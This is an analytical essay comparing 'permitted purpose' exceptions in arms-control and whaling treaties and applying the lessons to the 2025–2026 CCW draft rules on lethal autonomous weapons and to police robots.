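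The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states keep Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, but under strict limits. An army can, for example, test a gas mask against real sarin. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, limits each state to holding one tonne of these chemicals in total and acquiring one tonne in a year. The state must normally make them at one small facility, with limits on the size of the equipment. A second site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and other approved sites may make up to 10 kilograms each for research or medicine.

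A state must give the OPCW the location and a technical description of any new site at least 180 days before work begins. Every year it declares how much of each chemical it made, used and stored, and what it plans to make next. Inspectors visit the sites and monitor them with instruments. At the smaller sites they also check that the quantities fit the declared purpose. States report separately on their programmes for protection against chemical weapons, using forms in the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

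Under these rules, laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare anything or admit inspectors, even though 100 grams of nerve agent is more than enough for an assassination. This exemption does not cover protective work, so a military laboratory cannot rely on it.

One tonne of nerve agent could kill many people, and "research" is a broad term. The exception still works because a state that makes more than 100 grams of these chemicals a year at an undeclared site is breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claims. No chemical arsenal is publicly known to have come from a declared site. The nerve-agent programme that the United States accuses Russia of running was hidden, and the exception gave Russia no excuse for it.

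### Mines and cluster munitions kept for training

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Its retention clause lets them keep some to develop ways to find, clear and destroy mines, and to train people to do so. They may keep only the minimum number "absolutely necessary", but the treaty gives no figure. Each year they must report the types and quantities they hold.

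In December 2025, 58 states reported keeping mines for permitted purposes, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025). Of these, 22 had not filed a report that year. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from a campaign group's research project, puts the number at 62. It lists Bangladesh and Finland as each holding more than 12,000 mines and another 21 states as each holding more than 1,000.

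Some of these stocks are hard to justify as training supplies. Bangladesh holds 12,050 mines and reported using none of them for permitted purposes in 2024. It might say it is saving them for later courses, but it can hardly need that many if it used none in a year. Angola, which has one of the world's worst mine problems, got rid of its last 511 retained mines in 2024.

Even so, retained mines are a small part of the treaty's problems. The 23 largest holders together retain at least 45,000, while Ukraine, a member that missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile, last reported a stockpile of close to 3.4 million. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes increasing signs that Ukrainian forces have used anti-personnel mines since 2022, and extensive use by Russia, which never joined the treaty. Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since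 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), and mines kept for training probably contributed very little to that total.

A retained stock can become more worrying if its owner leaves the treaty. Finland has left, along with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026). The treaty no longer stops Finland from laying its training mines, but 12,000 mines would cover little of its border with Russia, so it would have to buy or make many more.

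The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 has a similar clause. Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many smaller explosives, called submunitions. The convention's *Basic Background Information* (2026) repeats the limit of "the minimum number absolutely necessary". The clause's list of purposes is longer than the one for mines because it includes developing countermeasures. But members must report how they plan to use the munitions and how they have used them.

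Only six members still keep live cluster munitions, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Germany has the most, with 77 munitions containing or accompanied by 4,851 submunitions. By comparison, members have destroyed 1.49 million munitions. The stricter reporting may have helped keep the numbers down, or these states may have found that they could train with dummies. States outside the treaty are mostly responsible for the weapon's revival. In September 2025, for example, Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026).

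### Whales killed for research

The clearest court ruling on how to judge a claim of permitted purpose is the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), which concerns the 1946 whaling convention rather than a weapons ban. Article VIII of the convention, as quoted in the ruling, lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government may set any limit on numbers it "thinks fit", and the convention does not define scientific research. Governments must report their permits to the International Whaling Commission, which consists of all the member states. The Commission's scientists review the plans in advance but cannot block them.

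In 1982 the Commission voted to halt commercial whaling. Japan withdrew its objection to the halt in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. Over 18 years it killed more than 6,700 minke whales there. In 2005 Japan started a larger programme, JARPA II, which aimed to kill 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. The convention allowed Japan to sell the meat. Australia took Japan to court in 2010.

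#### Testing the stated purpose

Japan at first argued that judges could intervene only if its decision had been arbitrary, plainly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings it accepted that the decision had to be "objectively reasonable".

The judges asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable ways of achieving its stated aims, and they expected Japan to explain why they were. They did not try to define science or to find out what Japanese officials privately wanted. Officials could have other motives, such as keeping a whaling industry alive, but the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed.

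JARPA II did badly on this test, as the International Court of Justice explains in its summary:

- The target for minke whales was about double that of the earlier programme, although the two programmes had much the same aims. Japan had also launched the new one before scientists finished reviewing the old one.
- By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to give the information it wanted.
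- Japan killed 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. In seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. It never revised its targets, yet it said the smaller catches could still produce useful results, which suggested that the targets had been too high.
- After about 3,600 minke whales had died, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, and neither concerned the programme's stated aims.
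- The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by making more use of other methods.

The judges held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them. They accepted that some of the work was science but found that it did not explain the scale of the killing.

The same reasoning would suit the words "types and quantities" in the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a government said that its stock of a sedative was for rescuing hostages, judges could ask whether it had trained medics and bought enough antidote, and whether the munitions would work in a building or only on a battlefield. But they might lack the evidence to decide, because states do not have to declare sedatives held for law enforcement, whereas Japan had published its research plan and its whale catches were known.

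#### Resolutions that did not bind Japan

Australia also argued that resolutions of the Whaling Commission showed how the members had agreed to interpret Article VIII. Some of these resolutions urged governments to kill whales for research only when other methods would not work. The judges disagreed with Australia because many of the resolutions had passed without Japan's support, so they could not be an agreement among all the members. Those that had passed by consensus only asked governments to consider other methods.

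But the resolutions still hurt Japan's case. Members had a duty to cooperate with the Commission, so Japan should have given "due regard" to recommendations that it assess non-lethal methods, but it failed to do so.

The OPCW's 2021 decision on chemicals that act on the central nervous system probably does not bind the states that voted against it. But if one of those governments sprayed an anaesthetic into a building, a court could still expect it to respond to the scientific findings on safety margins that the decision was based on.

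#### What Japan did next

Japan ended JARPA II, but in 2015 it began a smaller Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. It also stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over such cases. In 2019 it left the Whaling Commission, stopped whaling in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

The research exception to the whaling ban let Japan kill thousands of whales for purposes that were at best partly scientific. It probably also helped keep Japan in the International Whaling Commission for three decades, where it had to report its whaling. A stricter exception might have saved more whales, or it might have led Japan to leave in the 1980s and hunt without limits.

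### Germs for defence

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means preventing disease, for instance with vaccines). This works much like the general purpose criterion for chemicals. But the treaty sets no maximum quantity and has no inspectors. Since 1987 members have exchanged annual reports, which now cover biodefence programmes, but the treaty does not require these reports and many members do not send them. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto.

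The Soviet Union was one of those five, and one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. It secretly expanded its biological weapons programme just as the treaty was taking effect. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. In 1994 Meselson and colleagues showed in the journal Science that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the site. When American and British experts visited Biopreparat in 1991, their hosts said the work was defensive. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation the following year.

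The exception gave this programme a cover story, but the lack of inspections probably mattered more. Soviet leaders knew they were breaking the treaty, and narrower wording would not have stopped them. The drafters also could not have left the exception out, because doctors and vaccine makers need to work with dangerous germs.

The American projects that the New York Times disclosed in September 2001 are a harder case. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and had used it to make harmless bacteria. It also planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered, to test the American vaccine against it. Officials said all this was defensive.

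The bomblet was the project whose legality was most doubtful. The exception for protective purposes applies to germs and toxins. A separate paragraph bans weapons and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict" and does not mention protection. Critics argued that a copy of a germ bomb was therefore illegal whatever the reason for making it. A defender could reply that a copy built to study a threat is not designed for hostile purposes. That reading seems possible from the wording alone, but it would let any government build prototype germ weapons by claiming they were for study.

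There is no sign that the United States wanted a germ arsenal, so these projects are not comparable to the Soviet programme in intent or scale. But they were secret, and the United States had left them out of its annual reports. Another government would have had trouble telling them from the early stages of a weapons programme. Two months before the disclosure, the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to the treaty. It argued that the visits would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. That may have been true, but without the agreement other states had to take its word that its research was defensive.

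### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. Because a device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 banned members without nuclear weapons from making any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. In return, Article V promised these members the benefits of peaceful explosions, which the nuclear powers would carry out for them under international observation, but none of these members ever took up the offer.

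India did not join the treaty, but in 1956 it had promised Canada that it would use a Canadian-supplied research reactor only for peaceful purposes. The agreement did not define "peaceful" or provide for international inspections. In 1971 Canada warned that it would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach, and India did not accept this. In May 1974 India set off a device made with plutonium from the reactor and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

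India had never accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban, so its 1974 test was not a failure of that treaty, although it is sometimes cited as one. A promise about purpose alone had failed. The treaty's drafters had foreseen this problem and avoided it by banning nuclear explosive devices for most countries, whatever their purpose.

### Five questions to ask of an exception

These cases suggest five questions about any exception. Is the purpose defined? Is the quantity capped? Must states declare what they hold or do? Can outsiders inspect it? Who decides disputes? The table lists the answers for the exceptions that states have relied on.

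| Exception | Purpose defined? | Quantity capped? | Declared? | Open to inspection? | Who decides disputes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals for research and protection | Broadly | One tonne | Yes, except by the smallest laboratories | Routinely, at declared sites | OPCW members; a court only if both sides agree | No known arsenal from declared sites |
| Mines for training | Yes | No figure | Yes, but many reports are missing | Only if members vote for a mission | Members | Some large, idle stocks |
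| Cluster munitions for training | Yes | No figure | Yes, including use | No routine inspections | Members; a court only if both sides agree | Small stocks in six states |
| Whaling for research | No | By the state issuing the permit | Yes | Scientists review plans and results | A court, if both states accept its jurisdiction | Decades of doubtful permits, then a ruling |
| Germs for protection and peaceful uses | No | No figure | Voluntarily | No | Security Council, subject to veto | A vast secret programme |
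| India's "peaceful" use of a Canadian reactor | No | No | No | No | Nobody | A nuclear test |
| Toxic chemicals for law enforcement | No | No figure | Names of riot control agents only | Only on challenge, never yet used | OPCW members; a court only if both sides agree | Long dispute, suspected programmes, a divided vote |

The law-enforcement exception does poorly on the five questions. In the table, it is most like the exception for germs, although there are inspectors for chemicals, and OPCW members can vote to penalise a state without facing a veto. The 2021 decision improved the answer to the first question by ruling out one use of one group of chemicals, but the other four answers changed little.

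A precise definition of purpose seems to matter less than one might expect. The term "research" is no clearer for nerve agents than for whaling, but a state with nerve agents has to keep within a fixed limit and admit inspectors. Declaration seems especially valuable. Japan's whaling went on for decades, but it was public, and Japan eventually lost its case because of the published figures. The Soviet programme was far more dangerous, and other governments had only intelligence reports, defectors and an anthrax outbreak as evidence of it.

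### How much the cases prove

Seven cases cannot establish a general rule. They are also famous, and exceptions that worked or failed quietly attract less attention. Anyone who scores them already knows how they turned out, which makes it easy to find safeguards in the successes and gaps in the failures. An exception may also look sound only because nobody has discovered the cheating. In 1985, for example, the biological weapons ban would have looked much more effective than it was.

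A more serious problem is that states may accept strict safeguards only for weapons they do not much want. Few armies see a use for 77 old cluster munitions, so Germany loses little by reporting them. The Soviet Union wanted germ weapons and would probably have refused a treaty with inspections. If so, a government's desire for a weapon may cause both the weak safeguards and the violations. Stronger safeguards would then not have prevented the violations, and might only have led fewer states to join the treaty.

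Comparisons within a single treaty avoid part of this problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same members and inspectors for nerve agents as for police chemicals, but its rules for nerve agents are stricter. Police may not use them at all, and laboratories may make only small amounts without declaring them. This difference probably helps explain why American officials made firm findings about Russia's nerve agents but recorded only "concerns" about its work on incapacitating drugs. The stricter rules made the nerve-agent violation easier to identify but did not prevent it, and such rules may work less well for drugs that every hospital needs.

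## Defence and training exceptions in the draft rules on autonomous weapons

Exceptions for defence and training have also come up in the talks on autonomous weapons, where governments have yet to agree on any binding rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 members whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had a mandate to work on "a set of elements of an instrument". The mandate did not specify whether the instrument would be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on, and the group adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September 2026.

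### The retention clause

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) is the 18 December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems. It would have states "refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" any autonomous weapon that nobody could use within the law of armed conflict. One example might be a drone that attacks anything warm that moves, whether it is a soldier or a civilian.

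Under a retention clause that followed, states could keep, acquire or transfer such weapons "solely for the purposes of training and the development of countermeasures". They could have only the minimum quantity necessary and would have to destroy the weapons once they no longer needed them. An army that captured one of these drones could therefore keep it and try out ways of jamming it.

The clause drew criticism in January 2026 at an online meeting between the Chair and states outside the CCW, international organisations and campaign groups. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants called it a loophole for developing and acquiring forbidden weapons. The Chair replied that the clause came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Others objected that the convention makes an exception to a ban it creates itself,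 whereas the draft would let states keep weapons that the law of armed conflict already forbids. One participant added that the Chair had copied the convention's exception but left out the duty to report.

The critics were right that the December draft lacked a duty to report. Its exception for training was also looser than the one in the cluster munitions treaty, where "training" means teaching people to find, clear or destroy the munitions. The draft used the word without that limit, so it could include teaching soldiers to operate the weapon.

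A limit on quantity also works better for cluster munitions than for autonomous weapons, because an inspector can count shells. An autonomous weapon may be unlawful because of its software, and an army that kept one copy of that software to study countermeasures could later load it onto thousands of otherwise lawful drones. The army would also find it hard to prove that it had destroyed every copy.

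Even so, the clause would probably have done little harm, because few governments would have needed it. To rely on it, a government would have had to admit that it owned a weapon no soldier could use lawfully. A government that wanted the weapon would have insisted that careful soldiers could use it lawfully, and then the ban would not have applied. The cluster treaty avoids this problem because it defines the banned weapon by its construction, which the owner can't easily dispute. So the December draft's main weakness was the ban itself. The exception might have mattered if someone had caught a laboratory building prototypes. The laboratory could have said it was studying countermeasures, much as American officials said their copy of a Soviet germ bomblet was for defence.

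### The end of the ban on manufacture

The Chair circulated a new draft on 5 June 2026 and put the same text into a draft report on 7 July. He described these steps at the opening of the final session, according to the unofficial, machine-made transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) counted paragraph 34 of the July draft among the prohibitions that states had to keep. The Chair deleted that paragraph on 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left.

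Austria described the deleted paragraph as covering "manufacturing and other issues". According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair explained that some delegations could not accept the word "shall" because it implied a treaty. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. He suggested that future negotiations could return to the subject. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted it.

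The Chair did not mention the retention clause. It disappeared with the paragraph, unless one of the "numerous variations" he referred to had already dropped it. The critics of the exception had also lost the rule against making and stockpiling the weapons, and without that rule a state needs no permission to keep a few for training.

The report the group adopted mostly limits use, as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 did for poison gas, but unlike the protocol, it is not binding.

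Some existing law still applies to new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether they could lawfully use any new weapon they develop or acquire. Each member state carries out its own reviews. The United States and Türkiye are not members.

Treaty supporters were disappointed with the report but still wanted to build on it. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

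### Capability instead of purpose

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, describes the weapons that the rest of the text covers. A lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technological components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". It must be able to do this without intervention by its human operator and in a way that "results in loss of life". The lawyer Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

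India had wanted the words "designed to" in the description, according to the United Nations transcript of 31 August. Ireland called this a loophole, and Mexico warned that it would exclude a whole range of systems. On 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the Chair put on record the group's understanding that the description does not depend on the purpose a system was designed for or on its primary function. The group had considered such proposals but had not adopted them.

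Suppose a company sells a patrol drone that normally needs a human's approval to fire, but has a software setting that lets it fire without approval. Under India's wording, the company could say it had designed the drone for human approval, and critics might need the company's internal documents to show otherwise. Under the adopted wording, anyone with access to the drone could settle the question by finding the setting.

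The Chemical Weapons Convention needed a purpose-based rule because poisonous chemicals have so many civilian uses, but few civilian machines can find and kill a target by themselves. Paragraph 25 also only defines which systems the other paragraphs apply to, and doesn't ban any of them. A navy can more easily accept that its guns are autonomous weapons if this brings duties about testing and control rather than a ban. States would probably have fought much harder for a purpose test if the paragraph had defined a forbidden weapon.

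The main drawback of this approach is that the description may cover too much. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, but the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a modern military network, one sensor may spot a target, a separate program may check it, and whichever launcher is best placed may fire. Sari argues that, read literally, the description could include any sensor that can contribute to this process. States might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon, and he doubts that they intended this. The Chair said the new words meant the same as the old ones. Australia said the description was not meant to include systems that only give information to an autonomous weapon.

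#### Targets that people have already chosen

Paragraph 25 contains one carve-out, in sub-paragraph (a). A system falls outside the description if the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets before the weapon attacks. Choosing only a category, such as tanks, is not enough. As an example of a specific group, the Chair mentioned a particular formation that the personnel had identified.

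Ireland objected that the operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. That afternoon the Chair proposed adding a reference to the moment of engagement. He was thinking of weapons that lie dormant for a long time after someone has set their targets.

In practice, the distinction can be very small. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy a tank battalion last seen in a certain valley. The battalion is a specific group, so the drones would seem to fall outside the description. If the order were to destroy any tank in the valley, they would fall inside it. But drones that can't tell one battalion's tanks from another's would behave the same way in both cases. This exception could matter more than the retention clause would have, because an army could use it for ordinary attacks without having to admit that any of its weapons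 was unlawful.

### Does a "non-lethal" system escape?

The group's mandate covered "lethal" systems, and delegations argued until the final week about what that word excluded. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to drop it, arguing that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it. South Korea proposed adding "lethal force" to the opening sentence of paragraph 25. Panama's delegate objected that a civilian might lose a limb in an attack without dying, and asked whether the description would still cover the weapon. The adopted sentence refers to "loss of life" instead.

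Sub-paragraph (b) is there because that phrase, taken alone, could be read to exclude an attack that only injures people or damages property. In the December draft, it provided that a system still counted if someone used it merely to injure people or to destroy objects. The Chair recorded in September that the opening sentence and the sub-paragraph belong together, so the description includes any system able to kill, however people use it. It therefore includes an armed drone that destroys an empty lorry. It also includes nearly all weapons that could take off a limb, because they could also kill.

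Under paragraph 25, a government cannot exclude a weapon by calling it "non-lethal" on the grounds that it doesn't intend to kill anyone. For example, it could not exclude a robot that released the gas Russian forces used in the Moscow theatre by saying the gas was "not supposed to kill".

Weapons that rarely kill are harder to classify. A tear-gas canister can kill a person if it hits the head, so a literal reading of paragraph 25 would include a machine that chose its own targets and fired canisters at them. A government could reply that the phrase about loss of life refers to a weapon's normal effect, and the paragraph gives no death rate that would settle the argument.

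The only systems clearly outside the draft rules are those that cannot kill, such as a device that jams a small drone's radio. A laser that could blind people but not kill them also seems to fall outside the rules, although the CCW has a separate protocol against blinding lasers.

Under sub-paragraph (c), states may still change the description. The December version also mentioned "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". A government that wants an exception for non-lethal or defensive weapons could propose one in the next round of talks. Türkiye has already said on record that it considers paragraph 25 descriptive and open to later understandings.

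### Defending ships and bases

Many warships carry a rapid-firing gun, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect an incoming missile by radar and shoot at it without an order. The crew can switch the gun on and off, but a missile flying just above the sea may leave them only seconds to react. Similar systems protect bases from rockets, and others protect armoured vehicles from anti-tank missiles.

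In August, Czechia warned against a description that would automatically include defensive systems of this kind. The adopted description seems to include them, because the Chair's explanation of sub-paragraph (a) treats a system as autonomous when its crew chooses a category of targets and the system selects the individual ones. A crew does this when it sets a gun to fire at fast-approaching objects.

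Navies can keep these guns without an exception for defence, because the report does not forbid autonomous weapons in general. Crews must use the guns within the law of armed conflict and keep appropriate control over them. An exception would mainly free navies from duties such as testing and training, which a competent navy should be able to meet. As a precaution, Türkiye stated that one of the paragraphs on human control did not rule out autonomous self-protection within limits that a person had approved beforehand.

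#### The American exemptions

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, contains the best-known exemptions for defensive autonomy. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The 2023 version exempts four kinds of system from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, provided that they have no mode designed for autonomous operation;
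- autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only objects as targets;
- supervised autonomous weapons that select objects as targets in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming their electronics.

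These systems are exempt only from the senior review. They still need testing and an ordinary legal review, and their design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The exemption for crewed ships and bases is fairly strict. The weapon must have a supervisor, target only objects and respond to an attack on a particular place, so an official can't exempt it just by calling it defensive. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles, which the Pentagon added in 2023, is looser. A drone on its way to bomb an airfield is "on operations", and the exemption's wording does not seem to limit the drone's defensive weapons to stopping incoming missiles. They might also be allowed to fire at a radar or launcher that threatened the drone deep inside enemy territory.

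#### Why attack and defence are hard to separate

The law of armed conflict does not separate offence from defence. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", and the same duties to protect civilians apply to both.

The same missile can often be used for both defence and attack. The US Navy's SM-6 was built to shoot down aircraft and missiles, but in 2016 the Navy used one to sink a retired frigate in a test. Russia has fired S-300 air-defence missiles at targets on the ground in Ukraine. If a treaty exempted defensive missiles, other states would have to find out what each launcher's crew planned to shoot at.

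A weapon's location doesn't settle whether it is defensive. Automatic guns that protect a warship also let it sail closer to an enemy's coast and attack from there. An army that has seized territory will say that the weapons it places there are for defence.

Defensive systems can also kill the wrong people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Soldiers were supervising the batteries both times. Air defences save many lives, and no army would give them up over such accidents. But the accidents are a strong reason to keep the testing and training requirements for defensive weapons, including those that aim only at objects.

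#### A line based on targets

The ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. This limit would rule out attacking a bus carrying soldiers, which can be a lawful target but may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The December draft contained a similar limit on which objects could be targeted, but it was no longer in the July draft.

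The table applies the different rules to five examples.

| System | Within paragraph 25? | Exempt from US senior review? | Allowed under the ICRC proposals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gun that fires by itself at people approaching a base | Yes | No | No |
| Drone that hunts for any tank in an area | Yes | No | Yes, if it follows the other rules |
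| Missile fired at a tank that an operator has chosen | No | Yes, if it has no autonomous mode | Not affected |
| Jammer that can disable drones but cannot kill | Probably not | Yes | Not affected |

The gun guarding the base shows why "defence" is a poor test. Both it and the ship's gun are for defence, but the gun at the base would have to recognise when a person was surrendering, wounded or lost. A general exception for defence would permit both guns. The American directive exempts only the ship's gun, because its exemptions for defence apply only when the targets are objects. The ICRC's position would deny an army short of soldiers a useful way to guard its camps at night, but the army could still use sensors to raise the alarm and leave the decision to fire to a guard. The ICRC also fears that autonomous weapons built to attack people would spread from armies to police forces.

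### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Support for a treaty had grown during the year. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reported that more than 70 states were ready in March to negotiate on the basis of the Chair's draft. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states favoured binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol.

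The United States preferred voluntary norms. In March its delegation had rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Russia argued that existing law was enough. In September it had told other members that autonomous weapons had big advantages, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep control. China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

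CCW members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. On 21 November they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, the legal news service Jurist reported. Instead, they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding until after the drafting. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

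The new mandate requires the group to draft an instrument, not just elements of one as before. But the governments that blocked a treaty in November 2026 can do so again in 2028. Austria had warned in September that further deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes.

The OPCW's two-thirds rule might have led to a different result. If all 98 states on the campaign's list belonged to the CCW and voted in favour, they would make up 77% of its members. But the list includes states that were only open to negotiations, so the actual vote could have been closer. A majority also could not have forced Russia or the United States to accept a new protocol, because CCW protocols bind only the states that join them.

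Under the consensus rule, a reluctant government can demand an exception in return for its agreement, or it can have the whole rule removed, as happened to the paragraph on manufacture. Supporters of strict rules could avoid this by negotiating outside the CCW, as other governments did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Both treaties ban production and have only narrow exceptions, but China, Russia and the United States have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could restore the ban on manufacture, but the states best able to build the weapons would probably not join.

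## Police and border uses of autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could leave out police and border guards without an explicit exception, because the CCW covers war. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference of Disarmament, describes the CCW as a framework for weapons technologies "used in armed conflicts". A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars for the states that have accepted it, but excluded riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". CCW rules would therefore normally apply to an army that used an autonomous gun against rebels, but not to police who used the same gun against rioters.

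The experts' talks did little to close this gap. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS opened with a bracketed phrase that limited it to "the scope of the application of the CCW", and it did not mention human rights law. According to a United Nations transcript, Mexico suggested adding that the text did not affect duties under human rights law. A later draft referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law, another name for the law of armed conflict). That wording only preserves duties that police already have, though Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) welcomed it because it implies that other law applies too.

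The British campaign group Article 36 called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but its paper *Targeting people* (2019) dealt only with armed conflict, "in keeping with the CCW's mandate".

States could still choose a wider scope that includes policing, because the 2001 amendment lets later protocols set their own scope. In November 2026, they agreed to draft an instrument. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) notes that its content is still open. However, any one government could block a wider scope.

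### How the gap differs from the chemical exception

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies "under any circumstances", so it covers police use of chemicals. It permits some of that use, subject to conditions on types, quantities and reporting. A police robot outside the scope of a treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would face no such conditions. Researchers objected that Turkey's tear-gas mortar rounds were of a type unsuitable for police work, but the CCW treaty would give them no basis for a similar objection to the robot.

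Unlike a gap, an exception gives governments something to cite, as China, Iran, Russia and Syria did in 2021. A government could say that the CCW doesn't forbid its police to use autonomous guns, but not that the CCW permits it. The gap still seems worse for anyone who wants limits, because other states couldn't invoke a treaty rule or ask for inspectors.

A ban on using a weapon in war doesn't stop companies from selling it to police. Banning its manufacture would narrow this gap, because factories operate in peacetime and often sell to both armies and police.

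### What police and border forces have used

Most armed machines used by police are remote-controlled. A person watches through a camera, chooses the target and fires. There is no well-documented case of a police force using a weapon that selected and attacked a person by itself.

In July 2016, a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas. Police killed him by detonating explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot, which an officer controlled throughout. It was the first time American police had killed someone with a robot.

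San Francisco debated the same tactic in 2022, after a new California law required police to get local approval for military equipment. On 29 November the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with robots when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would do as well. The police said they might attach explosives to the robots but had no plans to attach guns. A week later, after protests, the board reversed itself and banned the practice while a committee reconsidered it. The proposal covered only remote-controlled robots, although the public argument was largely about "killer robots".

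Other police machines carry weapons meant not to kill. In June 2022 Axon, the company that makes Taser stun guns, announced a stun-gun drone to stop school shootings. Nine of the twelve members of its ethics board resigned, and Axon paused the project. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza fence in 2018, and Indian police did the same to marching farmers in 2024.

Israel has mounted remotely operated machine guns along the Gaza fence. In 2022 its army installed a remote-controlled launcher at a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. The launcher can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps it lock onto a target, but a soldier decides whether to fire.

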